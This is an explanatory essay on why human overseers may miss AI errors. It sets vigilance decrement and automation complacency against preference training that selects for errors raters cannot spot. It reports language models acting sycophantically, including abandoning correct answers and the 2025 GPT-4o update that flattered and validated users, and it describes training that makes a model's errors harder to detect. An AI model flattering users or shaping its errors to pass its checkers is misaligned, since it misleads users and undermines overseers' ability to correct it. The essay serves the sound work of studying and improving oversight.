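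Hosking and colleagues slipped in responses written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the matching response more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But the crowdworkers also found more factual errors in the mismatched responses, which had no reason to contain more. Their general impression of a response seems to have influenced their search for specific faults.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 responses themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. More assertive responses also got better overall ratings,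 with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall rating.

These figures are rates over groups of responses, so they can't separate lower sensitivity from greater leniency. Raters seem to judge assertive text more leniently whether or not it is right. Rewarding assertiveness could still eventually lower their sensitivity. If a model sounds hesitant where it is likely to be wrong, its tone helps raters spot errors, and training that makes every answer sound sure removes that clue.

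Whether this happened to released models is much less certain. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. They present this as preliminary evidence, since the two models differ in far more than their use of ratings. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

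### What raters reward

A second preference is for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Many abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, though GPT-4 was the least affected.

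To find out whether raters were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as being more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model used those features to predict which response the rater chose. It was correct on 71.3% of comparisons held out from fitting, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of the rater's choice, though not always the strongest. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

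No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can magnify small effects. Under the usual formula, a response with a 56% chance of winning has a reward lead of 0.24. With τ at 1, one exact solution multiplies that response's probability relative to its rival's by about 1.3. With τ at 0.1, which means a weaker penalty for straying from the original model, the multiplier is about 11. A lead for truthfulness grows in the same way, so the result depends on which features compete on a given question.

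When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They made a second version of the reward model by adding a conversation to the start of its input in which a user explicitly asks for the truth. Using this version to choose the best of several responses gave more truthful results, so the reward model could pick out truthful responses better than its ordinary scores suggested. At least some of the sycophancy therefore came from the raters' preferences rather than from their failure to spot errors.

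People's preference for agreement looks weaker in newer data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how much responses agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more and subtracted the share in which people preferred the one that agreed less.

| Who compared the responses | More agreeable preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable preferred | Gap (points) |
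|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request (Anthropic's dataset) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Users voting on their own prompts (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where the user was right, so agreement was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, but they add that data full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often scored agreement above correction, which is consistent with that possibility.

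### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model too sycophantic. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had realised something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

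The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

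Before release, the update's results generally looked good in automatic evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' enthusiasm, and it released the update.

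The trial could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would be expected to do well. The company had trained the model on one kind of approval and then checked it with much the same kind. This check could fail even if nobody was tired or careless, and the people who did notice something were those who spent a long time with the model.

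A single warm reply may look fine, but the pattern became plain within days once OpenAI looked at wider use, so this wasn't the kind of error that attentive people usually miss. Users can also like a reply without believing it, and OpenAI published no figures on wrong answers that users accepted. It called its explanation an early assessment and released no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a cleaner experiment on tone, found that training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average.

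OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last resembles the delayed ratings in *RLHS*.

### Annotators and users

Germani and Spitale (2026) wrote in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that OpenAI's statement had shown human raters rewarding cheerful, supportive answers, which the reward model then learned to prefer. (They prefer to call such a model complacent because a sycophant has motives and a model does not. Automation research uses the word for the person monitoring the system.) But neither of OpenAI's posts mentions paid raters. The feedback OpenAI named came from ChatGPT's users, and the two kinds of feedback differ in ways that matter for this comparison.

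Annotators usually judge answers to other people's requests. The developer can screen annotators, tell them to put truth before charm, give them more time, and pay them for accuracy, as Wen and colleagues did. Users get no instructions and rate answers only when they feel like it, so their ratings come from a self-selected group.

Users have better information than annotators about some things. They know what they meant by the question, and they may find out that the program crashed or the restaurant was closed. A thumbs-down after that is very informative, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people ask questions because they don't know the answer. A user with a mistaken belief is also the person least able to see that an agreeable answer is wrong, and an error that is subtle to that user might be obvious to an annotator who doesn't share the belief.

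Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data give some indication of how large the difference can be between judges with more and less at stake in the answer. On false or invalid claims about moral and personal matters, users in Chatbot Arena, who had the most at stake, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4 points, and the annotators in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it, by 2.3 points. When the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the users and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so these gaps can't all be attributed to the judge's stake in the answer.

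When developers add user feedback to annotators' ratings, they change the kind of training data as well as the amount. In experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues found that training on user feedback can teach a model to exploit what it knows about the person giving the feedback.

### How much training still depends on approval

Nobody appears to have published industry-wide figures. OpenAI's 2025 account lists several things its reward signals have to cover, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written guidelines and liked by users, but it gives no weights. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey treats human preferences as the standard source of reward and automatic checkers as a complement.

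Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a whole training process. It describes how the team trained a public base model of 106 billion parameters in eight stages, the first on example responses and the other seven by reinforcement learning. Four of the seven used automatic checks and covered mathematics and other reasoning, programming, general tool use, and longer programming tasks with tools. In the stage for following instructions, a language model graded responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The next-to-last stage trained the model as a search agent. The final stage, still called RLHF, used an AI judge to reward open-ended quality, which no program can check.

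Reward hacking was part of the reason for this order. The rewards that are hardest to cheat came first, and the preference reward came last, where it had the least time to do damage. It still affected the result, as the model's win rate in a standard comparison of creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0% during that stage.

Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human ratings or demonstrations, but human approval may still have shaped their model indirectly. The first stage of training used about nine million examples from public datasets, and many of the responses in them came from other language models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's open models. If those models had gone through preference training, their responses would have reflected some of their raters' preferences.

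One open model's recipe can't show how large commercial models are trained, and the number of stages is a poor measure of how much each one changes the model. But many developers outside Amazon plausibly divide the work the same way. They have good reason to let a machine check answers where it can, which leaves judgements of quality for writing, advice and conversation, though a model may make those judgements instead of a person.

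### When the judge is a program or another model

The argument about selection needs some judge, but the judge during training and the person who later checks the output need not be the same. For each kind of wrong answer, let j be the training judge's chance of accepting it and w the person's chance. If one pass of training multiplies the frequency of each kind by j, as in the example of the 100 answers, the person's false-approval rate becomes

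new rate = old rate + Cov(j, w) / J

where J is the average of j over the wrong answers before training, and Cov(j, w), the covariance, is positive when the judge and the person tend to miss the same errors.

In the original example, the person was the judge. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which can't be negative, so the rate could only rise or stay level, and it rose from 34% to 59%. If the judge accepted obvious and subtle errors equally often, the rate would stay at 34%. If the judge had the opposite blind spots, accepting 70% of the errors that are obvious to the person and 10% of the subtle ones, the rate would fall to about 15%.

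Automated tests can come close to any of these cases. A thorough set lets through few errors of any kind, while a thin set lets through whatever it doesn't cover, and the result then depends on whether people would have checked the same things. Wen and colleagues' two easy tests closely matched what hurried programmers try, so j and w were high for the same programs. A test that compares only numbers might instead pass a program whose output is full of garbled labels, which anyone would notice.

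The formula also assumes that w stays the same for each kind of error. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, models' solutions became harder to check when training rewarded only correct answers. Automatic tests can therefore stop training from selecting for human approval and still leave people worse at finding the errors that remain.

AI judges are harder to classify, because they learned from human writing and often from human preferences. Their instructions can also lead them to favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that sound good but might have this effect. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge whose rubric emphasised one of these values, and compared it with a model trained with a rubric that suppressed the same value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with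 the emphasis. The effect is modest, and they had chosen the values to produce it. When values were picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

Using a judge from a different company may not help catch errors on the hardest questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families scored close to the ceiling on multiple-choice questions, but gave identical wrong answers to the hardest ones. The likely reasons are shared associations or overlapping training data, though the results can't establish either. The test had models answer questions, and grading someone else's answer may go differently. If the same mistakes carry over to grading, a judge would accept the wrong answers it would have given itself, on the questions that a person without expert knowledge is least able to check.

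## Experiments on how people watch machines

The training experiments changed the model and, where people took part, tried to keep the judges the same. Since the 1940s, vigilance researchers have instead kept the signals the same and measured how well people go on noticing them. Their results are the best evidence for the vigilance-based account. They also support the argument that, even without selection, people may miss a larger share of a machine's errors as it makes fewer of them, even if those errors are no harder to see than before.

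### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British observers on patrol aircraft watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. According to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were well trained and obviously motivated, yet they missed more and more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked N. H. Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge later cited, to study the problem.

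Mackworth built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps but occasionally took a double step, which the watcher had to report. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives a rate of about 12 double steps per half hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. If the pointer moved once a second, about one step in 150 was a double step.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and many experiments have found it since. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) plots results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%. People also get slower. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated, highly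 automated radar display for two hours, with ten signals in each half hour, and took longer to notice the signals as the session went on.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Carelessness therefore does not seem to cause the decline. It also occurs in rats and jumping spiders, and caffeine counteracts it in both.

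### What changes in the watcher

Researchers have argued for more than 60 years about whether people lose sensitivity to signals during a long watch or only become less willing to report them. When the signal is an error by a machine, a watcher who becomes less willing to report it is like a rater who becomes more lenient, because both accept more of the machine's work.

Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two experiments published in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became stricter about what they counted as a signal, although detections did not fall in their experiment. J. Mackworth and Taylor asked people to notice brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity itself declined. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 analysis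 of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity across many more kinds of task.

Those losses of sensitivity may be partly an illusion. Most people in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms, so if they become stricter, they detect fewer signals but their false alarms have almost no room to fall. They then appear less able to tell signals from non-signals. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they included some words for other creatures, which were similar enough to tempt people into false alarms. When the researchers measured sensitivity using only the targets and these lures, the loss disappeared, but people still became stricter.

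McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last parts of a visual task for 99 young adults using psychometric curves, which show how often a person reports a signal at each level of signal strength. If the person becomes stricter about reporting signals, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes flatter. If attention lapses, the top of the curve drops below 100%, because the person misses even unmistakable signals. They found evidence of all three changes.

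Later work gives stronger evidence that people become stricter and lapse more often than that they lose sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of greater strictness and only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a preregistered study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. A commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, reanalysed data from 553 people on another task and found no change in sensitivity. It suggests that people in McCarley and Yamani's task had to remember a standard, and that this memory may have faded while their perception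 stayed the same.

Time on watch therefore seems mainly to make people more reluctant to report a fault and more likely to be inattentive when one appears. The tired rater in the worked example, who let through more of the obvious errors, behaved much like someone whose attention lapses. Klein and Feltmate warn that lapses can also lower measured sensitivity (d′), so a lower d′ does not prove that perception has worsened. They also think real losses of sensitivity may occur in some tasks.

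### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

How often a signal appears also affects how well people detect it. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The larger disk appeared in between 2% and 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. When it appeared more often, people detected a larger share of the larger disks but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to report one. The National Academies' review also describes better detection of more frequent signals as a general finding. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the rare-target effect.

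One explanation for part of the vigilance decrement is that watchers learn how uncommon faults are. At the start of a watch, people tend to expect more signals than will come, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies.

A calculation with signal detection theory shows how far this could go. Suppose a rater judges AI outputs with a constant sensitivity of d′ = 1.5, about the same as the rater in the earlier table of 100 outputs. The rater knows what share of outputs, p, is wrong, and rejects an output only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the false-approval rate is

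Φ( ln((1 − p)/p) / d′ − d′/2 )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ reverses Z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | False-approval rate | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 12.6 |
| 10% | 76% | 1% | 7.6 |
| 2% | 97% | under 0.1% | 1.9 |

The false-approval rate triples when the share of wrong outputs falls from 40% to 2%, even though the rater's sensitivity is constant, the errors are no subtler, and the rater isn't tired or careless. The level of suspicion that makes sense when four outputs in ten are wrong would lead the rater to reject far more good outputs than bad ones when only one in 50 is wrong. A rater who considers a missed error ten times as bad as a rejected correct output would be more cautious, but their false-approval rate would still rise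 from about 2% to 62%.

This is the best case for explaining false approval without selection. If a newer model is right more often, its users have good reason to check less and will probably miss a larger share of its errors. A company that compared false-approval rates before and after an update could see a steep rise even if training had done nothing to disguise the errors. The rise might not matter much, since the number of wrong outputs that get through falls by more than four-fifths (last column of the table). But the remaining errors may be more serious than the ones that disappeared, and people who have stopped checking are unlikely to catch them.

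The rare-target effect may be weaker for AI outputs than for disks. Watchers in vigilance experiments see a rapid stream of similar events, whereas someone reading a legal summary has more time and more ways to check it. Few users know a model's true error rate, so their suspicion may depend on the errors they happened to notice. In several studies cited in the National Academies' review, people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, whatever the later rate. People who learned to use AI when it made frequent mistakes may therefore check more carefully than people who start with a reliable model, though none of those studies involved AI.

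### Complacency and automation bias

How often a machine has faults affects what people expect of it, and as Bainbridge observed, people watch a machine less closely when it has a good record. Researchers call this automation complacency. A complacent pilot, for example, doesn't check whether the autopilot is holding the right altitude. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, even a wrong one, instead of looking for other information or weighing it properly. A doctor with this bias reads the computer's suggested diagnosis and gives too little weight to a test result that contradicts it.

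*Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) combines these tendencies in what Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley also cites Christopher Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves performance in routine conditions but can make outcomes more catastrophic in unusual ones. She notes that in a review of accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, 26 involved pilots who had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and interacting with it correctly. That count doesn't show how often pilots noticed a problem and dealt with it.

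People who lose track of a situation could compensate by paying more attention, but they are poor at noticing that they have lost track. Endsley reports that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how well people understood a situation and how well they thought they did. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

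### From autopilots to chatbots

Endsley lists five ironies of artificial intelligence:

1. AI is still not that intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent it is, the more obscure it becomes, so people can't easily judge its limits and biases or when to use it.
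5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it.

The first irony was about ChatGPT in early 2023, and models have improved a lot since then. That weakens the first irony but strengthens the third, the automation conundrum applied to AI. If Endsley is right, better models will leave people less prepared for the models' failures.

The fifth irony comes closest to the argument about selection, because it concerns a property of the output that makes errors harder to notice. People normally judge information by its source, its age and any conflicting evidence, and a fluent answer can leave all of these out. Endsley attributes the problem to the use of natural language and the chatbot's confident writing. On this explanation, a fluent model would be hard to check even if no rater had rewarded its fluency. The hidden biases in the fourth irony come from unrepresentative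 training data and flaws in development, not from any failure by users to notice them.

*Ironies of Generative AI* applies the older research to the time people lose when they work with AI. It gives four reasons for the loss: people move from producing work to evaluating it, the AI reorganises their workflow in unhelpful ways, it interrupts them, and it tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The last reason is similar to Bainbridge's observation that people are left with whatever the machine handles badly. People who spend the day evaluating are also in much the same position as Mackworth's watchers, although the paper does not measure missed errors.

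### Supervising a coding agent

In the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people wrote Python programs with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made an automatic check fail, and one with a silent defect that the check missed. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. In a billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

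Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required check, but in 23 of those it was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

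People who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. As Bainbridge would have expected, advanced programmers did better than beginners, fixing 57% of the silent defects compared with 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Measurements of eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

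The result most like complacency is that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they did one task with a correct program in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. But those 11 cases came from six people, and participants were about equally likely to fix a silent defect before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The researchers call the pattern suggestive.

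Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds they saw how their first three programs had performed, and one said that learning of an unexpected failure had made them check more thoroughly. Feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments, but everyone in this study received it, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

Four of every six programs in this experiment contained a defect, so it did not test the effect of rare errors. If the rare-target effect applies to code, programmers would probably miss more silent defects in everyday work with a reliable agent. However, one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more. In interviews before the experiment, some of the 12 regular AI users also said they deliberately checked less when little depended on the result. Missing an error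 because checking wasn't worth the time is different from looking for it and failing to find it, but both raise the false-approval rate.

Supervising agents on real work can also take far more attention than a short Python task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly give an agent permission to continue stop looking closely at what they are approving. An agent may also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. This position paper draws on earlier studies and people's own accounts, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no new measurement of how many errors people miss.

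### The faults were chosen in advance

In the experiments on clocks, radar displays, disks and code, the researchers decided which faults would appear. The double steps of Mackworth's clock hand did not get smaller when watchers missed them. Baddeley and Colquhoun set how often the larger disks appeared. Participants in the programming study worked with an AI agent, but the researchers had planted the defects.

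The older experiments keep the signals the same throughout a watch, so a fall in detection has to come from the watcher. This control is a strength, but it also means the experiments cannot show what happens when faults adapt to what watchers miss.

The programming study gives a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in the Conflicts task. If an agent's defects were split evenly between these two kinds, programmers would fix about 42% of them. If training on approval changed the mix so that nine-tenths were of the Conflicts kind, the same programmers, checking just as carefully, would fix about 15%. Each of the two rates comes from only about a dozen attempts, and nobody has shown that training would change the mix this much. But the fix rates for the two kinds of defects differ by more than the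 rates for beginners and advanced programmers do, so the kind of defects an agent tends to produce could matter a great deal.

A tired rater's approvals can leave more errors in a model, as the worked example showed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that such approvals may also favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's task harder. The watcher's state and the model's behaviour could then worsen each other, whereas a vigilance experiment measures only how the watcher changes. The paper does not test this possibility, which would require an experiment in which the faults that earlier watchers approved determine which faults later watchers see.

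## Telling inattention from selection, and what helps against each

Suppose a company finds that the people who check its newest model accept more wrong answers than they did a year ago. The checkers may have become tired or too trusting, errors may have become so rare that nobody expects them, or training may have left errors that look right. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra breaks will not help alert checkers who cannot see the mistakes, and a better training reward will not help checkers who have stopped reading.

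### What each explanation predicts

| | Vigilance-based account | Selection on approval | Existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item judged by a fresh rater | Few misses; they build up later | As many misses as later on | Little |
| More time and effort | Helps a lot | Helps little, unless it brings new information | Some, mixed |
| Rarer errors | Raters miss a larger share | No change if the errors are of the same kinds | Good for vigilance tasks, not for AI outputs |
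| Kinds of error that get through | All kinds, including obvious ones | Mostly the kinds that earlier raters approved | Some |
| New rater with different skills | Helps no more than any rested rater | Helps if the new rater has different blind spots | Some, hard to interpret |
| Further training on approval | No direct effect | More misses, if some wrong answers win more approval than others | Several experiments, the main one disputed |

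The first row needs care because someone who has used a reliable model for months may be well rested and still complacent. A rater counts as fresh only if they are rested, forewarned and still in practice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came fairly close to this by having each participant judge only one session, which left no time to tire. When a single AI advisor argued for one of two answers, people were right 51% of the time before the session and 49% after it. This shows that being fresh gave people little protection against a one-sided argument, but not whether training makes arguments more misleading, because the researchers told the advisor which answer to defend.

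Wen and colleagues' programmers worked slightly harder on the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Large increases in the time people spent did not consistently make them more accurate. But people in the coding-agent experiment who fixed a silent defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it. Effort probably helps when people have some way to expose the error and does little otherwise.

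What a person already knows also affects which errors they miss. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations in which language models argued for true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their own answer, false claims persuaded them as well as true ones did. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only when the person was already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in just 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. If raters are as easily persuaded of false claims as of true ones on unfamiliar subjects, training on their approval does little to favor true answers there.

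McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI provide the best evidence on new raters in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques other models' answers, and ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who saw its critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers.

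If the first raters had missed many problems through momentary lapses, an alert second rater should have caught more of them. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers an unfiltered sample. Reviews with critiques would have found more problems overall only if CriticGPT flagged more than a quarter of the answers, since 24% of a quarter is 6%. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT had made up.

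### An experiment that could separate them

Preference training can make errors both rarer and subtler, so a before-and-after comparison mixes two causes of false approval. To separate them, researchers could save copies of a model at several stages of preference training and have people judge outputs from all of them without knowing which stage produced which. The researchers would need an independent record of which outputs were wrong. They could then control three things separately:

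- *Training stage.* Like Wen and colleagues, they would calculate false approval only on questions that every copy got wrong.
- *Fatigue.* Randomly chosen raters would start fresh, and the others would start after two hours of similar work.
- *Error frequency.* Each batch would contain a fixed share of wrong outputs, such as 10% or 40%, whichever copy they came from. Raters would need practice with feedback to learn what to expect.

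Every batch of outputs should include the same set of planted errors. If raters catch the planted errors as often as before but miss more of the model's own, the outputs have probably changed. If they miss more of both, the raters have probably changed. A second group of raters, with different skills from those whose ratings trained the model, would test whether the model's errors fit the first group's blind spots.

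The results might resemble the example of the 100 answers, where the tired rater approves more of the obvious errors but no more of the subtle ones. After one pass of training with correctness held fixed, most of the wrong answers in that example contain subtle errors.

| False-approval rate | Rested rater | Tired rater |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 46% |
| After one training pass | 59% | 63% |

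Tiredness adds 12 points before training but only about 4 afterwards, because few obvious errors remain for a tired person to overlook. A fatigue effect that shrinks from one training stage to the next would therefore be a sign of selection. This pattern assumes that tiredness mainly affects whether people catch obvious errors, which is plausible from the vigilance studies but not established for AI outputs. If tired people also skip the difficult checks that expose subtle errors, fatigue might matter more after training.

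This experiment would need many more judgements if errors were rare. Under the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in false approval from 40% to 55% takes about 170 judgements of wrong outputs in each condition, and more if each rater judges many of them. To reach that number, people have to judge 1,700 outputs per condition if one output in ten is wrong, and 8,500 if one in 50 is wrong. At ten minutes each, judging 8,500 outputs takes about 1,400 hours.

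### When lapses enter the training data

The two explanations also interact when raters' lapses enter the training data, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose that a fraction f of the ratings comes from people under strain, and that strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The average preference then shifts by

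f × δ

If a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters and δ is 15 points, the overall preference rate shifts by 3 points, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. Where raters would otherwise be split evenly, 53% prefer the kind of answer strained raters favour, which gives it a reward lead of about 0.12. With τ at 0.1, one exact optimisation multiplies that answer's odds against the alternative by about 3.3.

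Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also make similar errors. With 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each team, the ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not enlarge it.

These numbers only illustrate the argument. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but has no ratings data of its own, and most of its evidence about strain comes from content moderators. It also predicts that strained raters will favour emotionally validating answers, which is different from missing factual errors. Testing one of its five predictions, that this preference grows with exposure to distressing material, requires records of individual raters that only companies have.

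*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides data on whether a person rates the same thing consistently. In one dataset, a person who saw an identical exchange of greetings three times scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, a person gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. When the same person rated two requests in that dataset that the researchers judged equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

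People who rated less consistently also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so their inconsistencies don't average out as random errors mostly would. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale. Someone who rates every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent raters would tend to have high averages even if they judged no more carefully.

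Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the results, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They think many ratings record opinions that people form on the spot, or no real opinion at all. The ratings are of harm and general preference, which have no answer key, so they don't show how often people approve wrong answers. The researchers also leave open whether filtering out unstable ratings would improve a reward model.

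Raters' lapses during training do not necessarily make a model's errors subtler. A model trained on a tired rater's approvals keeps more obvious errors, so a rested tester would accept only about 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 59% for a model trained by a rested rater. Despite its lower false-approval rate, the model trained by the tired rater is worse, because it makes about 34 errors per 100 answers instead of 27. Tiredness would make errors subtler if tired raters relied more on cues such as length or polish, because their approvals would then teach the model to supply those cues.

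### Remedies for inattention

The evidence for breaks comes from older vigilance research such as Mackworth's. In the example, a break that fully restored the tired rater would help much less after training than before, because rest does not make subtle errors easier to see.

Changing the work itself may also help. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use the system's known weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers drew on these experiences to make 12 suggestions for designing oversight tools, but did not measure whether the suggestions help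 people catch more errors.

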